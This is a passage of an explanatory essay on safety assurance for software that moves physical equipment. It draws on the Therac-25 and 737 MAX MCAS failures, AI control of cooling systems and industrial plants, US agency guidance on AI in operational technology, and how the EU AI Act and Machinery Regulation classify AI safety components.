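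AECL counted what functional safety calls random failures and ignored systematic ones. The Tyler fault was systematic, and the hospital's physicist could reproduce it at will once he had worked out the keystrokes and practiced typing them quickly enough.

Testing could not have supported such low probabilities either. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. That many hours without a dangerous failure would support a claim of about one failure in 900 hours, according to a rule of thumb that Ladkin gives.

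AECL made another unsupported numerical claim that did direct harm. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and its software and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine was at fault, partly because of that claim. AECL also told them that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

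Canada's radiation protection bureau had been more skeptical. In a November 1985 letter, it asked AECL to install an independent device to verify the turntable's position and to make dose-rate errors end a treatment instead of pausing it. AECL did not install the device, and it only reduced the number of times an operator could resume a paused treatment from five to three. Four of the six overdoses happened after the letter.

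### One sensor and a system that kept pushing

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too steep, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail.

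*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors but MCAS used only one at a time. These sensors sit outside the aircraft near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can damage them. The version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker uses two sensors.

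If the active sensor read falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its sensor readings differed by about 59 degrees, and MCAS activated four times.

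The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the others to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. Survival depended on who was in the cockpit, and a safety case should not rely on that.

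### How a reaction time set the hazard class

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload but should not by itself destroy the aircraft. At that level, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor.

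The rating depended on pilots responding promptly and correctly. Boeing expected them to treat an unwanted MCAS activation like a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognize a runaway stabilizer and begin to counteract it within about four seconds. An international panel that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

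Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds could be too short. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, which rated the failure "hazardous" during a tightening test turn if the pilot reacted in about four seconds and "catastrophic" if the pilot took more than ten. The severity therefore depended on the pilot's reaction time as well as the software.

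Boeing's simulator tests also made the problem easier to recognize than it was in flight, because the engineers moved the stabilizer directly without simulating a failed sensor. In the real flights, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that neither the safety assessment nor the tests covered how these alerts together would affect pilots.

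Boeing staff also considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot.

The pilots had little chance of filling these gaps. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

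Cost had influenced how Boeing described MCAS from early on. In 2013, employees planned to present it as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A threshold based on physical action could likewise encourage developers to describe their systems in ways that avoid stricter oversight.

### Which requirements would have helped

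A rule requiring special scrutiny of software that moves a machine would have changed little by itself. The Therac-25 was already subject to radiation safety laws in both countries, and the 737 MAX went through one of the most demanding approval processes for any product. More specific requirements look much more promising.

| Requirement | Therac-25 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| A limit independent of the main software | Would very likely have prevented the Tyler deaths, as the Therac-20's circuits show | A cap on total stabilizer movement would probably have left the pilots able to fly |
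| A second source for critical readings | A separate position sensor would probably have stopped the 1987 Yakima overdose | Comparing the two sensors would very likely have kept MCAS off in both accidents |
| Realistic tests of the human response | Could have shown that operators routinely resumed after errors | Could have shown that four seconds was too short amid several alarms |
| Disclosure of faults and test results | Could have alerted other hospitals after the first overdoses | Could have given the FAA a reason to challenge the "major" rating |

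In Tyler, the turntable was in the position the operator had requested, so a position sensor alone might not have caught the mismatch. A circuit that cut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse would have been a better defense. The protection also has to be separate from the software. Looking back after 30 years, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

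Testing how people will respond to a failure is harder than adding a circuit, because a test pilot who expects the failure will react faster than an airline crew that doesn't, and no simulator session can include every distraction. This is a reason to limit the damage a slow response can do, as well as to seek a better average reaction time. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop medical devices partly addresses this by calling for a fallback state as well as evidence that users can step in.

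An independent assessor might have helped in both cases. The FDA let the Therac-25 onto the market through premarket notification, the 510(k) process. A reviewer with a duty to examine the fault tree would probably have asked why it left out programming errors. The 737 MAX was formally subject to independent review, but the FAA delegates some of its work to "authorized representatives", who are employees of the manufacturer. At least four of them at Boeing knew of the ten-second result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

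No single requirement accounts for everything that went wrong. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's final investigation listed nine contributing factors. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing one software error at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe, and warn that some companies stop investing in safety once they meet a standard.

### Aviation's record

Strict assurance can still be effective, despite the 737 MAX crashes. The House committee called two crashes of a new model within five months extraordinary, given the advances in aviation safety over the previous two decades. Bloomfield and Rushby found that no modern aircraft accident came from software failing to meet its specification, which suggests that certification catches many coding errors. MCAS is consistent with that finding, because it lowered the nose when its sensor reported a steep angle, as its designers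 had specified. The Therac-25, whose maker had much weaker software practices, failed because of ordinary programming mistakes.

Aviation's safety record does not separate the effect of certification from the effects of pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the investigation of every crash. Still, the record is a good reason to repair the certification process instead of abandoning it.

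It is only partly true that Boeing and the FAA failed to apply the process properly, as its defenders could also argue. An FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violations of its rules, and Boeing was not required to share the ten-second result. The House committee concluded that the rules themselves needed fixing if an aircraft that complied with them could crash twice.

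### What regulators changed

The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, and in February 1987 it had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL revised its repair plan five times. The final version added a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single abnormal pulse, an independent sensor on the turntable, and interlocks that blocked the beam if the equipment was in the wrong place. A further safety analysis could not establish high confidence in the software that controlled beam scanning and energy, so AECL also added computer-independent interlocks for those functions.

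The FDA also expanded its guidance to cover software. At the time of the accidents, only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries from medical devices. Congress extended this requirement to hospitals and other health care facilities in 1990.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, following similar decisions by China, the European Union and Canada, and let it fly again in November 2020. In the redesign that Boeing described in 2019, MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes address the failures in both crashes without requiring pilots to react faster.

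The NTSB issued seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted the FAA to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond to dangerous failures, and to require similar reassessments for most other passenger planes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires makers of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. This is a narrow physical actuation threshold because it requires only disclosure. The amount of protection still depends on the assessed hazard.

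## Machine learning that runs cooling systems and industrial plant

Companies can use machine learning to advise the control-room operators of large cooling systems and industrial plants, or let it change the settings itself. Google moved from advice to direct control in its own data centers between 2016 and 2018.

### From advice to control in Google's data centers

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that servers give off. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described software that recommended better settings for this equipment. Google and its AI company DeepMind had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the building's energy efficiency. Two more groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating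 limit. Operators reviewed the recommendations and made the changes themselves.

In a test at one live data center, cooling used 40% less energy. Overhead, which includes cooling and all other energy not used for computing, fell by 15%. If overhead had been 20 units of energy for every 100 units used for computing, it would have dropped to 17, reducing total energy use by 2.5%.

By August 2018 the software was changing the settings itself, at several data centers. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the idea came from the operators. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The new system repeated a cycle every five minutes:

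1. Software in the cloud collects the latest readings from the cooling system's sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. The software discards actions that break its safety limits or that it has little confidence in, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
4. The data center's own control system checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits, then carries it out.

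Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Rule out actions in which the software has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again on site |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
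| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the equipment |
| Rules and heuristics | Provide ordinary automation to take over from the AI |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the AI at any time |

Half of these (failover, smooth transfer, the backup rules and the override) concern taking control away from the software. None of these were needed while operators made every change by hand, so in this case physical actuation did create new safety work. Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

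Even so, efficiency at launch was 12% better than the historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. These figures measure the electricity needed for each unit of cooling, so comparing them with the 40% figure from 2016 doesn't show whether advice or control saved more. They also compare one period with another, and other things may have changed in between.

Later trials made a fairer comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to a university's chiller plant and to a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They alternated days between the new software and the usual controls, and measured energy savings of about 9% at the university and 13% at the other building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field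 experiments, not a lasting rollout.

Reinforcement learning software uses the results of actions to learn which ones bring a reward, in this case low energy use. Every five minutes, the software read 50 measurements and evaluated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. For each combination, it predicted the energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. Several networks made each prediction, and the spread between their results served as a measure of uncertainty.

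Suppose the water leaving a chiller must not exceed 7°C. For one combination of settings, the networks predict 6.6°C on average, with a spread of 0.3°C. If the software adds twice the spread as a margin, it gets 7.2°C and discards that combination. When no combination passed, the software handed control back to the building's ordinary rules.

Luo and colleagues call the software's outputs "recommendations", but they amounted to physical actuation because they reached the equipment without a person acting on them. The building management system received the settings, ran its own safety checks, changed an action if necessary and passed it to the equipment.

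### Recent deployments in plants, grids and waterworks

Machine learning now directly controls some far more hazardous equipment. Yokogawa (2025), a maker of control systems, announced in October that several AI agents were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses chemicals called amines to remove gases like hydrogen sulfide, which is highly toxic, from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Early results showed 10% to 15% less use of amine and steam, about 5% less power use, and far fewer manual interventions by operators.

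According to Honeywell (2026), the company's Experion Cognition system makes recommendations and also takes automated decisions to prevent abnormal situations. Honeywell demonstrated it in June 2026 as a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it the following quarter. In several pilots, it predicted trouble an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm.

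Other companies have limited their systems to giving advice. In November 2026 Evonik described a program called COMPAS, which its Oxeno business uses at chemical sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Operators see the program's suggestions on a dashboard and make the final decision. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. Electricity grids have advisory tools as well. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) gives the example of GridOptions, which supports operators at the transmission company TenneT.

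Water utilities seem to be at an earlier stage. A project with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts will test machine learning that controls disinfectant doses at a full-scale wastewater plant, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* (August 2026). Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes a product that keeps learning while it works alongside a plant's existing controls. RLCore claims savings of 15% to 25% on chemicals and energy.

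In these cases, the AI's level of control doesn't match how dangerous the process is. An AI directly controls a unit that handles toxic gas, while grid operators, who have plenty of experience with automation, only get suggestions. The performance figures come from companies that sell or use the software. They mostly measure efficiency, and a figure such as a 10% saving in steam doesn't measure how often the software brought the plant close to a dangerous state.

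### What the agencies advised in December 2025

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance on AI in operational technology with seven other agencies, including the FBI and the national cyber security centers of Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies classify uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels.

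| Level | What is there | The agencies' examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control room systems for one process or line | Models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
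| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that manage production and store plant records | Models predict maintenance needs and support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents improve business processes, and other tools look for threats in plant and company data |

Predictive models typically belong at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of the guidance's examples at the lower levels are advisory, and only those for local controllers come close to running equipment. Practice had already gone further when the guidance came out, as Yokogawa had announced the Fadhili agents five weeks earlier. Honeywell's product is part of a distributed control system. The agencies place such systems at level 2, where their example is a model that alerts operators.

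The levels show where software sits in a plant. To describe how much it can do there, the agencies distinguish "more passive" AI from "active" AI. Passive systems produce recommendations, which a plant can put through its existing process for reviewing changes. Active systems directly influence control, and the agencies urge caution with them because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI actively updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state as points at which a person can step in.

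This is close to the line between advisory output and physical actuation, though the word "more" suggests a scale. The main recommendation is also a matter of degree, because it says plant owners should "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop and leaves them to decide how much is acceptable. In announcing the guidance, NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop only for "critical decisions".

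The agencies are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model can invent a plausible but false answer, and because developers usually build some randomness into its output, it may respond differently to the same readings. The warning depends on the software's technique and purpose, not on whether it controls equipment. A language model that wrongly tells an operator that a tank is empty could cause an accident without controlling anything, and the agencies list giving false information to decision makers among the dangers.

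Elsewhere, the guidance is more lenient about passive systems, perhaps too lenient. In a fictional example, a company considers a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the agencies name is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure seems more dangerous, particularly if the company has cut back routine inspections because it trusts the model.

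The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a way to return to traditional automation or manual operation. They advise owners to set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's performance falls below a safe level, and to include AI failures in their existing safety procedures. They also recommend designs that push data out of the plant network to the AI over designs that give the AI lasting access to the network.

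Falling back to ordinary automation has an advantage over relying on a human approver, because engineers know how the old controller behaves and can test it. But the old controller may have to take over when the plant is in a state that its own settings would never have produced. Suppose an AI controller runs a pressure vessel at 9.5 bar instead of the usual 8. If the AI fails, the old controller takes over with the pressure only 0.5 bar below the shutdown limit of 10, instead of 2 bar below it. A company therefore has to test the handover from the most extreme state the AI may reach, as well as testing each controller separately.

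Following the document is voluntary for plant owners. The agencies state that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

### Replies from industry

Early comments in the trade press were favorable. An industry response in SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* supported the caution about language models, calling them unpredictable and hard to explain. In TechRepublic's *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*, a commentator named Dankaart welcomed the agencies' coordination and noted that most AI guidance is about ordinary IT.

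This is weak evidence that plants can follow the advice. The agencies thank BP and five security or networking firms by name, but not Honeywell or Yokogawa. Control-system makers like these two have a stronger interest in how much autonomy a plant may allow. Some vendors do sell a version of the recommended arrangement. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* presents the approach of Xylem Vue, a water software business, in which AI agents coordinate work and people must validate certain critical decisions.

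### Approval at the speed of control

Whether a person can approve each action depends first on how often the software acts. The controller on a pressure vessel may adjust a valve several times a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve each adjustment. Every five minutes, the cooling software in the trials by Luo and colleagues chose setpoints, the targets that ordinary controllers then try to reach. If an operator spent one minute on each of the day's 288 decisions, approval would take nearly five hours a day for a single building, and one person could cover at most five buildings while doing nothing else.

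Google's operators had found this kind of work too laborious, even though decisions were far apart by industrial standards. Approval is much more practical for rare decisions, such as starting up a unit or changing the product. Honeywell's average warning of five to ten minutes might also give a person time to consider a proposed response. But some warnings may be much shorter than the average, and a plant in trouble may need several responses at once.

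The agencies cite latency as a reason to limit AI control without a human in the loop, but waiting for a person adds more delay. Latency is a reason to keep an AI system out of processes it is too slow for, or to give it only decisions that can wait, but it doesn't justify requiring human approval.

Operators also need a basis for rejecting a proposed change. They can see that a proposed temperature is absurd, but they cannot compare it with 100,000 alternatives, and a good surprise may look like a bad one. Gamble and Gao quote a Google operator who was amazed that the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. An operator who had to approve each change might well have rejected that one as a mistake, and after a few such errors might start to accept everything.

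### Operators who approve, and operators who take over

There is some evidence that approval becomes routine, although the clearest figures come from outside industry. Users of the Control-IQ insulin pump accepted about 90% of its recommended doses unchanged, even though their own health was at stake. In simulated control rooms, AI advice has improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload. But as operators come to depend on the advice, they may become less aware of the state of the plant. They may then do worse on problems the software misses, even though they do better on those it detects.

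A plant might be able to detect that operators are approving actions without thought before this causes an accident. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant to examine whether a control system's existing records can help predict how operators will respond to alarms. Eye trackers and caps that measure brain activity can provide similar information, but operators may find them intrusive in daily work. If the existing records are good enough, a company could use them to look for operators who approve everything within two seconds. Identifying these operators would not solve the problem, and making them wait ten seconds before approving might not either, because they could spend that time without thinking about the decision.

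Like the FDA, the agencies warn that operators can lose skills, and they add that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also expect human involvement to keep operators in practice for emergencies. Requiring human approval can have this benefit even when it rarely catches an error, but only if operators work out their own answers, because pressing "approve" gives little practice in running a plant.

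Honeywell sells Experion Cognition as an answer to the retirement of experienced staff, saying it can help newer operators run a plant as a veteran would and let each operator cover a larger area. That could make routine operation safer. But if the AI fails during an abnormal event and the fallback is manual operation, a less experienced person has to take over a larger area. Plants that hire on this basis need a fallback that doesn't rely on veterans' skills, and an automatic one is the obvious choice.

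### Whether fixed limits protect better

A fixed limit works at any speed and doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Both cooling projects relied on one, with the on-site system checking each action whether or not anyone was watching. For frequent decisions, fixed limits almost certainly protect better than human approval, but they also have gaps.

Luo and colleagues separate limits on actions from limits on results. Software can always obey a limit on its own settings, such as a maximum pump speed. Obeying a limit on results, such as a maximum water temperature, requires predicting how the building will respond, and they found they could not guarantee compliance. They tolerated small violations and made manual adjustments where necessary. That is acceptable for office cooling, but a plant where a violation could kill someone needs a separate device that measures the result and acts on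 it, like the shutdown system on the pressure vessel.

A limit can also be too simple for the hazard. Suppose engineers allow wastewater software to choose any disinfectant dose from 2 to 8 milligrams per liter. A dose of 3 may be enough on most days. If the flow doubles, the water spends half as long in contact with the disinfectant, and the same dose may leave dangerous microbes alive even though it is within the limit. An attentive operator might notice the problem, but a limit that raises the minimum dose with the flow would prevent it at any hour.

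Tight limits cost money, as Google accepted when it narrowed its software's range, so companies will want to relax them. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. Each change to the limits is a single decision that affects everything the software does afterwards, and engineers can spend days testing it before approving it. Human approval is far more useful for these changes than for each of the 288 settings a day that follow.

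## The European Union's rules for AI in machines and safety components

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will impose binding duties on some of the software covered by the non-binding December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and a system can be high-risk whether or not it moves anything.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, clarified which systems count as high-risk, and put machinery under separate rules.

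### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or the safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organization checks the product against the law before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

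Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. These fall into eight areas, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In critical infrastructure, AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway".

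The product route relies on lawmakers' earlier decisions about which products are dangerous enough to need an outside check, so it excludes most household gadgets. The Omnibus also excludes products that need an outside check only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

### What counts as a safety component

The Act defines a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function", or one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or their property. The definition depends on the component's purpose or the consequences of its failure, and does not mention actuators.

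The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the definition to examples from many industries, and the Commission has published further draft examples for critical infrastructure. The table shows examples from both.

| AI system | Does it move anything? | Safety component? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software that stops a robot when a person enters its cell | Yes | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
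| Software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance | Yes | Yes, if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | A fault would endanger people |
| Software that schedules household heating to save energy | Yes | No | A fault would only cause discomfort or higher bills |
| Software that recognizes heavy objects on weak bridges | No | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse |
| Robot that patrols a heating plant and looks for problems | Yes | No | It can detect problems but cannot intervene |

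The heating scheduler shows an advantage of the EU's rules over an actuation threshold, which would cover the scheduler and every smart thermostat. The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because the bridge software, like the patrol robot, seems only to detect problems. The Commission says the bridge software directly protects the structure, but a patrol robot that missed a gas leak could also leave people in danger.

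The definition does not mention physical action, but the Commission sometimes treats such action as evidence of a safety function. It counts software that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component but excludes a traffic analysis platform, partly because the platform does not directly trigger changes. It also excludes a tool that warns electricity operators of coming outages, noting that the tool does not "act on itself". It excludes a forecast of grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability.

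The Commission treats predictive maintenance differently in its examples for products and for infrastructure. For products, it counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could hurt someone. For infrastructure, it excludes a maintenance predictor that is only one precaution among several. The other safeguards are a reasonable ground for the difference, but a company that comes to rely on the predictor may later cut back those safeguards.

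None of these examples is final. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also drafted them in May 2026, before lawmakers adopted the Omnibus.

### How the Omnibus changed the definition

Lawmakers thought the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk, so they specified that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimization, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Automating a task therefore does not by itself make software a safety component.

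The company that supplies the AI decides its intended purpose, which gives it an incentive to describe a safety function as an efficiency feature. Boeing's employees had a similar incentive when they planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Article 6(1b) limits this tactic by treating the AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the company calls it.

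Article 6(1b) does not mention property, but the definition still does. If an optimizer could wreck an expensive turbine in an empty building, a lawyer could argue either that the definition protects the turbine's owner or that Article 6(1a) removes that protection. The ambiguity probably matters little for deaths and injuries, but it could matter a great deal to an insurer.

### Four systems under the Act

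| System | Physical actuation? | High-risk? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-based guard on a robot arm | Yes | Yes | Product law on machinery |
| AI insulin controller | Yes | Yes | Product law on medical devices |
| Software that schedules a water plant's pumps to save electricity | Yes | No, if a fault endangers nobody | None |
| Software that ranks job applicants | No | Yes | Listed use in employment |

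A robot guard uses a camera to monitor the area around a robot arm and a trained model to stop the arm if it recognizes a person. Because the guard is meant to prevent injury, it is a safety component, and EU machinery law requires closer checks for such devices.

The software that plans the arm's movements could count as a safety component under the second half of the definition, because it could injure someone by making the arm hit them. But the product route also requires a third-party assessment, and machinery law does not require one for every robot arm. If a conventional light beam guards the arm, a learning-based motion planner could fall outside the high-risk category. It would then face fewer AI-specific duties than a camera used only to stop the arm. Functional safety standards lead to much the same result.

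The Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems, such as automated insulin controllers, in class III, its highest class. Software that only informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or above. All of these classes require an outside assessment, so an AI insulin controller and an AI dose adviser are both high-risk under the AI Act. The FDA distinguishes between recommending and delivering insulin, but the AI Act's classification does not.

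Whether the AI Act applies depends more on a system's technique than on its physical effects. The Act defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An insulin pump that used a dosing formula written by engineers could deliver the same doses as an AI-controlled one without being subject to the Act, although it would still have to comply with medical device law.

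Suppose software at a water plant starts and stops pumps to use electricity when it is cheap, while separate controls keep the reservoir above a safe level. The software operates physical equipment, but it is not high-risk because a fault would raise the electricity bill without endangering anyone. By contrast, the Commission treats an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network as a safety component, even though the sensor doesn't move anything.

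If the same software also chose the disinfectant dose, a fault could leave dangerous microbes in the water. That should make it a safety component under Article 6(1b). But recital 55, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, describes infrastructure safety components as systems that the infrastructure can function without. The Commission's bridge example follows this idea and compares the software to an emergency button. A strict reading of the recital would exclude a dosing controller because the plant needs it to function. That result would be perverse, and the binding text of Article 6(1b) should outweigh a recital, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided the question.

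Annex III of the AI Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The listing doesn't depend on physical danger, because the Act also protects fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. Software that performs only some minor tasks, such as converting résumés into a standard format, can avoid high-risk status, but not if it profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by their predicted performance almost certainly profiles them.

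This example shows that an actuation threshold could not replace the high-risk category, because lawmakers wanted the category to cover more than physical harm. It does not show that such a threshold would miss physical dangers.

### What machinery law requires of components that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, six days later than its original text stated, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

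Part A of the regulation's first annex lists products that a manufacturer may not certify alone. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Machines with such a system built in are on the list too, though only that system needs the outside assessment. The assessor is a notified body, an independent organization that a national government has designated for this work. A manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

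- The notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then makes sure that production matches it.
- The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system.
- The notified body checks each unit individually.

Part B lists products that manufacturers may assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, to all the relevant requirements. It includes devices that detect people near machinery. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer could argue that a model that stopped learning before sale does not, and that a robot guard using it belongs only in Part B. On the Commission's reading, the guard would be high-risk in either case, but under Part B the manufacturer might not need a notified body.

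The regulation also sets safety requirements for machines with self-evolving behavior. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise as the behavior changes after sale. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

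The movement-space rule applies directly to physical action and resembles an independent limit. An engineer can test whether a robot arm stays within its permitted space much more easily than whether its model always makes good decisions. But the robot can still crush a hand within that space, so the limit does not replace a guard.

### What high-risk status demands

The AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk AI systems on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

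| Duty | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them and test the result |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases that could cause harm |
| Documentation | Prepare evidence of compliance for the authorities and instructions for users |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
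| Human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it safely |
| Accuracy and robustness | State the system's accuracy, and plan for faults, for example with backups |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the system from attacks, including tampering with its training data |
| Quality management | Maintain written procedures for design, testing and responsibility within the company |
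| Conformity assessment | Demonstrate compliance before sale |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect data on performance, and report serious incidents |

The Act makes some of these duties stricter for some high-risk systems than for others. Human oversight has to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so a controller that acts by itself could need stronger measures than one that waits for approval. The cybersecurity duty also covers tampering with training data, which the FDA's guidance leaves out.

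High-risk status does not always require an independent check. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. Providers of job screening software and of AI safety components for water or electricity networks assess their own systems. This is a surprisingly light requirement for infrastructure, because IEC 61508 requires an independent person to assess even a SIL 1 safety function, and a high-risk AI component in a power grid may protect far more people than a machine guard does.

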